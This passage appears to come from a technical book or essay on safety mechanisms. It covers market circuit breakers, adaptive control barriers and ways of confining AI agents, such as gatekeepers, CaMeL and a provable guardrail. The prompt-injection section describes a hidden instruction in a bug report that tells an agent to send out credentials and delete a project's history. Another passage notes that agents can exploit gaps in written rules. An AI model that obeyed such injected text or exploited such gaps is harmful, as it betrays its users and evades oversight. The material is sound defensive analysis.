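After a turbulent 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese stocks, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, the second only seven minutes after trading reopened. On January 7 it reached both again, the session lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) recount these events in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* to motivate their theory of how halts affect prices.

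The thresholds were only two percentage points apart. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that another small fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited some evidence from China that selling intensified near the 7% threshold as people tried to trade before the halt. It suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%.

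The seven minutes fit this explanation, but they don't prove it. Chinese stocks had also moved violently in 2015, before the breaker existed, so the index might have fallen 7% on those two days without it. Since the regulator withdrew the rule within the week, there are very few other days to compare them with.

### The magnet effect

The *magnet effect* is the idea that an approaching halt speeds up the fall. Chen, Petukhov and Wang derived it from a model of a market without any of the flaws that usually justify a halt. Two groups of investors trade one stock that pays out at the end of the day, and they disagree about how much it will pay. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock, and they adjust their holdings as news arrives. If trading stops, they can't adjust, and bad news could ruin any optimist who owes money, so optimists refuse to have any debt when trading stops.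 Without borrowers there can be no lenders, so every investor must have all their wealth in the stock. The pessimists accept this only at a price that matches their own low expectations.

Suppose the stock would sell for \$100 if everyone were an optimist and \$90 if everyone were a pessimist, and pessimists own 10% of the wealth. In the simplest version of the model, where the disagreement is constant, the price $S$ without a breaker is an average weighted by wealth:

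$$\frac{1}{S} = \frac{0.9}{100} + \frac{0.1}{90}, \qquad S \approx 98.90.$$

When the breaker closes the market, the price has to be \$90. A breaker set at \$90 would thus stop trading on news that would otherwise have left the stock near \$99. If pessimists owned half the wealth, the price without a breaker would be \$94.74, which is closer to \$90. This smaller difference explains why a breaker amplifies volatility most when the pessimists are few, a result Chen and colleagues call surprising.

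A circuit breaker affects prices before it halts trading. As the price nears the threshold, optimists sell to reduce their borrowing, which lowers the price further. The breaker therefore makes the price more likely to reach the threshold in a given time. This increase in probability is negligible far from the threshold and generally grows as the price falls. It disappears right at the threshold, where a halt is almost certain with or without the effect.

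The Lucas critique applies to safety limits such as circuit breakers. Records from before a breaker existed understate how often it will trigger, which may lead regulators to set the threshold too close to normal price movements.

In the model, the breaker lowers the median gap between a day's highest and lowest price, almost mechanically, because it cuts off the largest falls. It can also raise the median volatility during the day. A regulator who tracks only the daily range would see an improvement and miss this harm.

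Because the model starts from a market with no panic or error, it mostly measures the harm a halt does. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), finds that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which some traders place mistaken orders for a limited period and others have standing orders, also for a limited period, to sell if the price falls. Both periods keep running while the breaker stops trading, so fewer of these orders reach the market and the price moves less. The halt helps because the mistake ends at a set time whether or not the market is open. A 15-minute halt would not help in this way with a pandemic, which lasts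 far longer.

### Testing the theory on futures

Chen and colleagues also tested their predictions on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring the market's distance from the nearest breaker threshold at each moment. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as this distance shrank, volatility and trading activity rose and further falls became more likely than equal rises. Close to the threshold, volatility rose faster and faster.

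All four findings agree with the theory. But the market comes close to a threshold only on very bad days, when prices are usually volatile whether or not an exchange has a breaker. The findings alone therefore can't show how much of the extra volatility came from fear of the halt. A clean comparison would need the same market on the same day without a breaker, which exists in the model but not in the data.

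### March 2020

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt four times in ten days. The Working Group gives the following times and declines from the previous close.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
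| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The group included representatives of the exchanges and advisers from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities. It concluded that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. The evidence that the halts worked mechanically is strong. All of the more than 9,000 stock symbols stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three mornings with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were on average about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts did not drive buyers and sellers away.

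The claim that halts calmed the market is harder to support. The group measured how much quoted prices changed from one second to the next and found that the changes shrank soon after trading resumed. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, and the group notes that the first 15 minutes of a day are often the most volatile. Quotes would probably have settled somewhat later in the morning anyway. The group also concludes that later volatility was near January levels, but in its detailed analysis the median was close to the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts, and only exchange-traded products came back near their January level.

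The group compared the halt days with January and with other days between February 24 and May 1. Neither comparison shows how a day as bad as March 16 would go without a halt. Between the introduction of the price bands and the group's March 2021 report, the index fell 6% or more on only five days, and four of those were the halt days. On the fifth, March 11, the fall reached 6.07%. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, also found that returns stabilized on average after trading resumed (DerivSource), but comparing prices before and after a halt doesn't show what would have happened without one either.

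The group concluded that the available evidence doesn't support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, because the index kept falling after each halt and ended up at levels with no particular connection to those thresholds. This reasoning misses part of the theory, which is about how fast prices fall as they approach a threshold and doesn't predict that they will stop there. On March 16, the index fell as much as 12.18%, within one percentage point of the second halt, but didn't reach it, which is better evidence against the effect.

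Three of the four days could hardly have shown a magnet effect at 7%. The bad news had arrived overnight, the futures had already fallen by their 5% limit before the stock market opened, and the halt came almost immediately, after one second of trading on March 16. Only on March 18 did the index approach the threshold gradually, over about two hours, so the review's evidence on how people behave before a 7% halt comes mainly from that day. The group did not judge the 20% threshold, because the index has never come close to it under the present rules. That threshold is the most like the model's, since it closes the market for the rest of the day.

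Hui Chen, one of the theory's authors, looked at the same month and saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the S&P 500 neared the halts. He told Vereckey that the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts." The exchanges, by contrast, took the orderly trading afterwards as a sign that the halts had worked. Both could be right about what they measured, but neither could measure how the market would have behaved on those days under a different rule.

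Chen recommends wide thresholds and says regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a different model to reach a related conclusion, that triggering halts by volatility rather than price reduces the magnet effect. Such a trigger removes the fixed price that traders rush to beat, although they could still try to predict when it will be reached. The Working Group values the present rule partly because it is simple and familiar. Several members of an earlier task force, on whose work the group built, at first doubted that halting so soon after the open made sense, but accepted it as they gained experience with the rule.

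### AI agents that react alike

AI agents could change how a market behaves near a threshold. In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from those of public policy. She was describing a future risk, and said that on present evidence trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

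The size of such an effect depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose each of 100 trading programs sells once, when an index has fallen by that program's trigger percentage, and each sale lowers the index by another 0.1 percentage points. If the triggers are 1.2%, 1.4% and so on up to 21%, bad news that lowers the index by 2% sets off nine programs in turn, and the index ends down 2.9%. If all 100 triggers are 2%, the same news leaves the index down 12%. The average trigger is much lower in the second case, but the main difference is that all the programs sell together.

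The index is read once a second, so a breaker at 7% would interrupt the second fall only if the sales took longer than that. Even then, the unsold positions would remain when trading resumed. The handover to other markets would also matter more, because people on a conference call stop the futures by hand, and programs can trade far more than people can in the minute that takes.

Breeden said the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations that could show which features of agents cause herding. She suggested the work could also explore whether regulators need a new way to restrict or halt trading market-wide when malfunctioning AI models cause a crash, similar to today's circuit breakers. The Bank had already told Parliament in April that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Reuters' *Bank of England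 says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read the speech as a possible move toward AI-specific rules, but Breeden only raised the need for market-wide breakers as a question.

A simulation can vary how similar the agents are and run the same trading day with and without a halt, which is impossible with historical records. But the simulated agents would have to know about the halt. If they didn't, the results would resemble records from before a breaker existed, and a regulator relying on them could again set the threshold too close.

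## Learning the unknown dynamics while the system runs

A designer can let the safety filter measure how people and programs behave while the agent works, instead of simulating their behavior. Control engineers have three main families of methods for doing this. Adaptive barrier functions assume the equation for the dynamics is right and estimate its unknown constants. Gaussian-process methods assume the missing part of the equation is a smooth function. Conformal methods assume almost nothing, but they guarantee only an average error rate.

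### Adaptive barrier functions

Suppose the other customers of the online service add load at a constant rate $\theta$ that nobody has measured, so $\dot x = u + \theta$. Subtracting a fixed margin for the largest possible $\theta$ wastes capacity when the real one is small. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, let the filter keep an estimate $\hat\theta$ and adjust it continuously. Their model is $\dot x = f(x) + F(x)\theta + g(x)u$, where only $\theta$ is unknown. For a single constant, the update law is

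$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\gamma\,\nabla h(x)\cdot F(x).$$

The *adaptation gain* $\gamma$ sets the speed, and the estimate always moves in the direction that makes the model more pessimistic about $h$. The proof uses the function $H = h - (\theta-\hat\theta)^2/(2\gamma)$. Nobody can calculate $H$, because it contains the true $\theta$. But in its rate of change the terms with $\theta$ cancel:

$$\dot H = \nabla h(x)\cdot\left(f(x) + F(x)\hat\theta + g(x)u\right).$$

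If the filter keeps this expression nonnegative, $H$ never falls. If $H$ also starts nonnegative, the system stays safe because $h \ge H$. This starting condition requires a gain $\gamma \ge c^2/(2h(x_0))$, where $c$ is the largest possible error in the first estimate. With $c = 0.2$, the gain must be at least 0.05 for a service at 60% load and at least 0.2 for one at 90% load.

The proof doesn't require $\hat\theta$ to approach $\theta$. In the load example $\nabla h\cdot F = -1$, so the estimate rises at the rate $\gamma$ forever, whatever the load does, and the agent has to withdraw jobs faster and faster. Taylor and Ames avoid this by making $h$ flat away from the boundary, so the estimate changes only near it. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) showed in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* that a filter of this kind can switch its command on and off at high frequency.

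The requirement $\dot H \ge 0$ is also stricter than the usual barrier condition. Taylor and Ames use an example to show why they couldn't simply relax it. For the system $\dot x = \theta + u$ with the safe set $-1 \le x \le 1$, a controller that meets only the usual condition, with an estimate in place of the true $\theta$, ends up in a cycle that repeatedly leaves the set.

Lopez and colleagues restore the usual condition by adding a margin:

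$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\left(f(x) + F(x)\hat\theta + g(x)u\right) \ge -\alpha\left(h(x) - \frac{\vartheta^2}{2\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\vartheta$ is the largest error that the estimate can have. The smaller set $h \ge \vartheta^2/(2\gamma)$ is forward invariant. With $\vartheta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the margin is 10% of capacity. Raising the adaptation rate $\gamma$ to 2 cuts the margin to 1%, but Lopez and colleagues warn that fast adaptation has well-known bad effects in practice. They prefer to reduce $\vartheta$, and halving it cuts the margin to a quarter of its size.

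They do this with *set membership identification*, which keeps every value of $\theta$ consistent with the data. For example, if the agent adds load at 0.05 per minute and the total rises at 0.15, with a measurement error of at most 0.03, then $\theta$ lies between 0.07 and 0.13. Further measurements can only remove values, so the margin never grows, and Lopez and colleagues prove that the system stays safe as it shrinks. In the load example, the learning comes from this step. If the filter keeps $\hat\theta$ within the remaining range, the update law pushes $\hat\theta$ to the top of that range and holds it there.

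In a simulation of an aircraft flying a half loop, the filter limited the pitch rate, the speed at which the nose turns upward, to 50 degrees per second. Measurements narrowed the ranges of possible values for two unknown aerodynamic constants by 63% and 90.5%, and the aircraft reached 97.9% of the permitted rate. On a second flight path, the ranges narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the motion provided less information about one of the constants.

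### The Rohrs counterexample

All of these proofs assume that the equation is right except for its constants. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several earlier adaptive controllers stable under similar assumptions. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that these controllers could become unstable when the real system had fast dynamics that the model left out.

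In their best-known example, the controller assumes that the output $y$ follows $\dot y = -y + 2u$, which engineers write as the transfer function $2/(s+1)$. The real system has an additional factor:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The extra mode dies out in a fraction of a second with hardly any oscillation, so it looks harmless. The controller has to make the output behave like that of the reference model $3/(s+3)$. One input that causes instability is $0.3 + 1.85\sin(16.1t)$.

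To see why, consider simple feedback $u = -ky$. In the assumed model, every gain $k$ above $-0.5$ is stable, so a proof about that model has no reason to limit $k$ from above. With the extra mode, the exponents of the solutions satisfy

$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0,$$

and the system is stable only if $31 \times 259 > 229 + 458k$, or $k$ below about 17. At that gain it oscillates at $\sqrt{259} \approx 16.1$ radians per second, which is the frequency of the input.

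The controller adjusts its gains by multiplying the tracking error $e$ by a measured signal $w$ and integrating the product. If $e = a\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$ and $w = b + c\sin\omega t$, the integral is

$$\int_0^t w\,e\,d\tau = \tfrac12\,ac\cos(\varphi)\,t + \text{bounded terms}.$$

The first term grows without limit unless $\cos\varphi = 0$, so the gain drifts. If the model is right, adaptation removes the error and the drift stops. With the extra mode, the system can't match the reference model at high frequencies, so the error persists. A disturbance in the measured output can have the same effect at any frequency, and even a constant one is enough.

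A constant disturbance makes the drift easy to calculate. Suppose the controller should hold the output at zero, but the sensor reads 0.5 too high. With an adaptation gain of 1, the update law is $\dot k = z^2$, where $z$ is the sensor reading. The loop settles quickly compared with $k$, so $z = 0.5/(1+2k)$ and

$$\dot k = \frac{0.25}{(1+2k)^2}.$$

Starting from zero, $k$ reaches 5 after about 15 minutes and 17 after about eight hours. Then the output begins to oscillate, which increases $z^2$ and makes $k$ grow faster. During those eight hours the sensor reading falls from 0.5 to about 0.014, so an engineer watching it would see steady improvement until the failure.

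### The repairs

The 1983 report concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. In the journal version, Rohrs and colleagues (1985) limited this conclusion to algorithms used exactly as published. They also discussed a possible remedy, giving the system enough varied low-frequency input that the correct gains stand out from the errors. They called this part of "a delicate engineering tradeoff", because the same kind of input can cause the instability if its frequency is too high.

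Other repairs change the update law. A *dead zone* stops adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance could explain it. In the example with the faulty sensor, a dead zone of 0.5 keeps $k$ at zero. *Leakage* constantly pulls the gain back toward a chosen value. If the law becomes $\dot k = z^2 - 0.01k$, the gain settles at about 1.5. *Projection* stops the gain at a fixed limit, such as 10. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodeled dynamics for linear systems whose states engineers can measure.

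These repairs made adaptive control practical, and a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes it as widely used in industry. But each repair requires knowledge from outside the model. A dead zone has to be at least as large as the disturbance, and a projection limit of 10 is safe only because the real system stays stable at gains up to 17. An engineer who knows nothing about the extra mode can't choose that limit.

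Adaptive barrier functions have the same weakness. In Taylor and Ames's example, $\dot x = \theta + u$, the controller $u = -\hat\theta$ with the update $\dot{\hat\theta} = 2\gamma x$ satisfies $\dot H \ge 0$, and $x$ swings back and forth within the safe set forever. If the input acts with a lag $\varepsilon$, the equation becomes

$$\varepsilon\,\dddot x + \ddot x + 2\gamma x = 0,$$

and the swings grow for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a lag of 0.1 minutes and an initial error of 0.5 in the estimate, $x$ leaves the safe set within 18 minutes. Adding a damping term, so that $u = -\hat\theta - kx$, prevents this if $k > 2\gamma\varepsilon$. The designer therefore needs a bound on the lag, as in the earlier calculation with a missing state variable, and faster adaptation makes the requirement stricter.

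### Robust adaptive barriers

Recent designs combine adaptation with the margins engineers use against disturbances. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) does this for systems that change in steps, when the model's parameters are wrong and the disturbances are bounded. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves a safety guarantee that holds however large the errors in the measured rate of change are, as long as they are bounded. In three simulations, including a drone flying through a narrow gate in an unknown crosswind, its controllers used about as much of the safe set as methods that know the exact model.

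Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, tested their adaptive barrier filter on a real robot arm that polished an aluminium plate. The arm had to keep its contact force within limits that changed when the tool passed over an edge. The adaptive filter kept the force within these limits, but an ordinary barrier filter did not. Set membership identification made the adaptive filter about 48% less conservative in simulation and about 30% less on the arm.

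The method needs a bound $\varepsilon$ on everything the model doesn't explain. Kim and Sloth set it to 0.0008 in simulation and 0.35 on the robot, more than 400 times as large. They describe it as a tunable number that depends on disturbances, measurement noise and unmodeled dynamics, so the designer chooses by hand how much unmodeled behavior the guarantee covers. This is reasonable for a polishing tool because engineers can repeat the test many times under the same conditions, though Kim and Sloth note that one coefficient would drift as the tool wears.

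### Gaussian-process barriers

If the designer doesn't know the form of the missing term, the model becomes $\dot x = u + d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the unknown rate at which customers add load when the service is at load $x$. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Given some measurements of $d$, it produces a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ at every load. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows away from them. The filter plans for the upper edge of a confidence band:

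$$u \le \alpha(1-x) - \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x).$$

The guarantee depends on choosing $\beta$ so that the true function stays inside the band. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\beta\sigma(x)$ at every $x$ if

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\left(I + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

Here $R$ measures the noise and $I$ the amount of information the measurements can provide. $B$ is an upper limit on how irregular $d$ can be. The designer measures irregularity with a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the values of $d$ at two loads are related. The designer has to assume $B$ because the data don't supply it.

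If all the measurements come from loads below 70% and the kernel treats loads more than about 10 points apart as nearly unrelated, the band at full load is almost as wide as it was before any measurements. If the standard deviation there is close to 0.2 per minute and $\beta = 3$, the agent has to withdraw jobs at nearly 0.6 per minute. A kernel that relates distant loads gives a much narrower band there, but only because the designer assumed that customers behave at full load much as they do at 70%.

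That assumption fails for the customers described earlier, who add no load below 80% and then rush as the service fills up. The most common kernel, the squared exponential, describes functions so smooth that any function that is zero over a whole interval must be zero everywhere. No finite $B$ is correct for these customers, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though every measurement below 80% would agree with a prediction that customers never add load. Rougher kernels can describe this behavior, but their bands widen faster away from the data.

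### Conformal methods

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of a forecast range from the size of past forecasting errors. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), extended it to data whose distribution changes over time. Suppose the filter forecasts a range for the load that customers will add in the next minute, and the designer wants the real value to fall outside it 10% of the time. Let $m_t$ be 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The method adjusts a working error level $a_t$ by

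$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(0.1 - m_t).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.005, a miss lowers $a_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the range, and a correct forecast raises it by 0.0005. When $a_t$ is below 0 the range covers every possible value, so a miss is impossible, and when it is above 1 the range is empty, so a miss is certain. Therefore $a_t$ always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

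$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T m_t - 0.1\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

For $a_1 = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the right side is $0.905/50$, or about 1.8 percentage points. The bound holds however the customers behave, even if they are hostile or change their habits every day.

The bound applies only to the average miss rate over the whole period. At one forecast per minute, 10,000 steps take about a week, and the guarantee allows around 1,000 misses in that time. The misses can also be consecutive, and starting from $a_1 = 0.1$, the first 23 forecasts can all be wrong before $a_t$ falls below 0. The method counts a load slightly above the range the same as one that crashes the service, so it gives no guarantee about when the first serious miss will happen.

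The bound also requires the range to sometimes cover every possible value. While this only makes a weather forecast unhelpful, in a safety filter it means that no command is safe against everything in the range, so the agent has no permitted action when its forecasts have been worst.

### Adaptive probabilistic certificates

A designer can also estimate the probability that the system will stay safe and update the estimate as data arrive. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simulated car on a road with unknown friction. The controller keeps a probability distribution over the friction coefficient and uses it to calculate the probability of staying in the lane over a set period. A barrier condition limits how quickly this probability may fall, and the theorem guarantees that its expected value stays above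 a chosen level, such as 90%.

In 30 simulations on icy roads, the safety probability stayed above 90% however far ahead the controller planned. Two comparison controllers kept the lane when they planned 20 steps ahead but not when they planned 10. Wang and colleagues also had language models translate a user's instructions into starting estimates and safety limits. When the user wrongly said that an icy road was dry, the models set the starting friction estimate between 0.82 and 0.90 on average. The estimate then fell to about 0.35, close to the true value, and the car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of the runs, depending on the language model.

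However, the probability in the theorem is computed from the controller's current belief about friction, so the theorem can hold while the car is in danger. Suppose the road is icy, the starting estimate is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the measurement noise is 0.3, all values within the ranges that Wang and colleagues tested. After 36 readings of exactly 0.35, their update formula gives an estimate of 0.625 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The estimate is still far too high, but its standard deviation has fallen because the formula reduces it by the same amount whether a reading agrees with the estimate or contradicts it.

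### When behavior shifts

Friction, drag and stiffness suit these methods because they change slowly and sensors can measure their effects at any time. Customers' habits may change while the filter is still estimating them. Suppose the filter measures once a day how fast other customers add load, with a standard error of 0.05 per minute, and the true rate drifts by up to 0.002 per minute each day. Averaging more days reduces the noise but includes more outdated behavior. Averaging eight or nine days works best, and it leaves an error of about 0.025 per minute however many years of records exist. The margin therefore can't shrink to zero, and the designer has to assume a limit on the drift.

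Drift is particularly bad for set membership identification, which never restores a value it has removed. If the data have narrowed $\theta$ to between 0.09 and 0.11 and the true rate then rises to 0.13, noisy measurements may remain consistent with the old range for a while, and the filter uses a rate that is too low. Extending both ends of the range each day by the maximum possible daily drift fixes this, but only if the assumed limit on the drift is correct.

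A good safety filter also prevents the system from collecting the data that matter most. In the earlier example, the customers' rate rises steadily from zero at 80% load to $m$ at full load, and the agent can cope with $m = 1$ but not with $m = 1.25$. Below 80% the two cases look identical, and at 82% they differ by only 0.025 per minute. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, separating the two cases by four standard errors takes about 256 measurements at 82% load but only about 10 at 90%. Without any information about $m$, however, the filter has no proof that going to 90% is safe.

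With this steady rise, a designer could raise the load in small steps, since even for $m = 1.25$ the agent can bring it back down from anywhere below 96%. But if customers do nothing until 95% and then rush together, the designer can't predict the rush from measurements at 90%. Retry storms also start suddenly like this. Raising the load in steps is safe only if the designer already knows that the reaction grows gradually.

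Experiments on people can also change the behavior they measure, since customers who notice the agent testing higher loads may start to rush earlier. An operator could test on a small copy of the service, where an overload does little harm, but customers have less to lose there, so they may not rush as they would on the real service.

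## Confining an agent to interfaces that can be modeled

A small test copy of the service is safe for experiments because the agent there can't reach anything else. A designer can limit an agent permanently in a similar way by confining it to an *interface*, a defined set of operations through which it can affect anything outside itself. The three operations of the scheduler with 100 slots are an example. Confining the agent this way makes modeling easier because the designer writes the rules that the model describes.

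### Gatekeepers

In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that people can be sure of controlling very capable AI only if they build it to provably satisfy human-written requirements. Large neural networks are too complex to verify directly, so Omohundro's version for them puts a *gatekeeper* between the network and the world. People write a formal rule for acceptable actions, and the AI system submits an action with a proof that it follows the rule. A small program checks the proof and lets the action through only if every step is correct.

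A gatekeeper can check a proof from an untrustworthy AI system, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark puts the size of a proof checker at 300 lines of Python. A gatekeeper only refuses actions, while a safety filter looks for the nearest safe alternative. A gatekeeper therefore suits payments, where doing nothing is usually safe, better than driving.

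Omohundro's example is the DNA synthesis machine, which he says many suppliers sell for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what it makes. He wants something much simpler than the simulation of a human body that Dickson imagined. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them with a secret cryptographic key, and the machine would make only sequences with a valid signature. If someone tampered with the hardware, it would erase its keys.

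The invariant is that every sequence the machine has made was on the board's list. Proving this requires a model of the machine but not of the biology. The board's decisions depend on the biology and may be wrong, but the theorem doesn't cover them. With Ammann's protein test, the proof would have to include some of the biology.

Placing the check in the synthesis machine also answers an objection from *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that limiting AI systems to being tools is unstable, because anyone can run the tool in a loop, asking it which action to take next. A gatekeeper in the machine works the same way whoever or whatever sends the request. But every machine needs one, and a single supplier of unguarded machines would be enough to get around the check.

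### Controlling where data can go

AI agents that handle email and files face a different threat, *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarize the problems users have reported with a project. One report contains hidden instructions to send the developer's cloud credentials to a stranger and delete the project's history. Each step is an ordinary command the developer has permission to run, so the logs look normal.

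Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) restricts how data can move between an agent's operations. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model receives the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to call the necessary tools. Another model reads untrusted material such as emails, but has no tools and can only supply values such as an address. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the call. For example, the policy for changing a password requires the new password to come from a trusted source.

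An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the program. It can still change a value, but the policy determines whether that value may reach a particular tool. These limits hold however badly the models behave, as long as the interpreter and the policies are correct.

CaMeL's designers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this performance as comparable and says CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks.

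Other researchers have since measured a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL solved only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack. The paper's own system solved 59, though a small share of attacks on it succeeded. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a different language model, and it solved 49 of the 97. These results depend heavily on the model and the setup, so they don't give a single reliable estimate of how much usefulness the defense sacrifices. But in the second test, CaMeL and an extended version of it refused the same 17 tasks even without an attack. Another 22 tasks failed under both because the program didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably reduce those failures.

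CaMeL also needs a description of each tool's output format, because the model writes its program before it sees any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that the system works reasonably well only with these descriptions for every tool, and calls writing them a modest, one-time job. That is true for an organization's own tools, but another company can change its tool's output without notice.

Each CaMeL policy applies to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the whole program before it runs. They translate the program into a finite set of states and use a model checker to examine every path. The model allows each loop to repeat or stop after any pass, which makes it a sound overapproximation, so the check sometimes blocks a safe program. The check can also cover liveness, for example that someone eventually resolves or escalates every security incident. They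 tested the extension on seven unsafe plans they wrote for a security team's agent. It caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they had chosen properties that CaMeL can't express. The check shows only that the plan calls the operation for resolving an incident, so the intruder may still be in the network after a plan that passes has run.

### A guardrail with an invariance theorem

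*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves what amounts to a forward invariance theorem for an agent's actions. The agent has to submit each action as a structured record, which a fixed program translates into logic. A solver then checks whether the action, the current state and the safety rules are consistent. If they aren't, the system refuses the action and the state stays the same. This is simpler than Omohundro's gatekeeper because the agent doesn't have to write a proof.

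In their money-transfer example, the state is

$$s_t = (o_t,\ \ell_t,\ p_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the total sent so far, $\ell_t$ is the limit and $p_t$ is the agent's privilege level. The starting state is $(0, 500, 1)$. The transition function has two operations:

$$\text{transfer } a:\ \ o_{t+1} = o_t + a, \qquad \text{change limit to } \ell':\ \ \ell_{t+1} = \ell'.$$

The safety rules are that the total sent, $o_t$, must not exceed the limit, $\ell_t$, and that the limit can differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10. Suppose the agent tries to send 600 in six transfers of 100. The first five go through, and the system refuses the sixth because the total would exceed 500. The agent can't raise the limit first, because its privilege level is 1. The argument depends on the total never falling, so the record format has to exclude negative transfers.

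The theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the rules, so does every later state, whatever the agent proposes. The proof is by induction, as it was for the scheduler. It assumes that every action passes through the checker, that the agent can't change the rules or the recorded state, and that each real action does what its record describes and has no side effects outside the model. That last assumption is premise 2 of the general argument about open systems.

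The checker made no errors in tests with the five language models that produced valid actions. A simpler guard that judged each transfer separately was right only half the time with four of them. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. Wu and colleagues present the experiments as illustrations rather than statistical evidence, and the theorem predicts a perfect score when the rules cover every attack in the test. They acknowledge that the system proves only that nothing violated the written rules, so an agent can exploit gaps where people forgot to write a rule. They think the method suits short lists of firm prohibitions better than broad business constraints.

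### Twenty payments a day

Suppose a firm lets an agent make at most 20 payments a day, of at most \$50 each, to payees on a list. Let $n$ be the number of payments today and $S$ the total spent today. The gatekeeper allows a payment of $a$ dollars only if the payee is on the list, $0 < a \le 50$ and $n < 20$. It then adds 1 to $n$ and $a$ to $S$, and resets both to zero at midnight.

The firm wants to know that $S \le 1000$. This is always true, but it isn't inductive. From a state with \$980 spent in three payments, the rules would allow another \$50. That state can't occur, and the stronger property

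$$n \le 20 \quad\text{and}\quad S \le 50n$$

excludes it. A payment changes $S$ to $S + a \le 50n + 50 = 50(n+1)$, and it happens only when $n + 1 \le 20$. Both conditions therefore always hold, and $S$ never exceeds $50 \times 20 = 1000$. No fact about the agent or the payees enters the proof.

The guarantee limits spending per calendar day, so the agent can spend \$1,000 just before midnight and another \$1,000 just after, and the firm can lose \$2,000 in a few minutes. To prevent this, the gatekeeper has to limit total payments over any 24-hour period. The guarantee also requires the bank to carry out each request only once. If software between the gatekeeper and the bank resends requests that get no answer, and the bank treats them as new, actual spending can exceed $S$.

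Other harms lie outside the invariant even if all the software works:

- A listed payee can spend the money on something harmful, because the list approves the payee and not the purpose.
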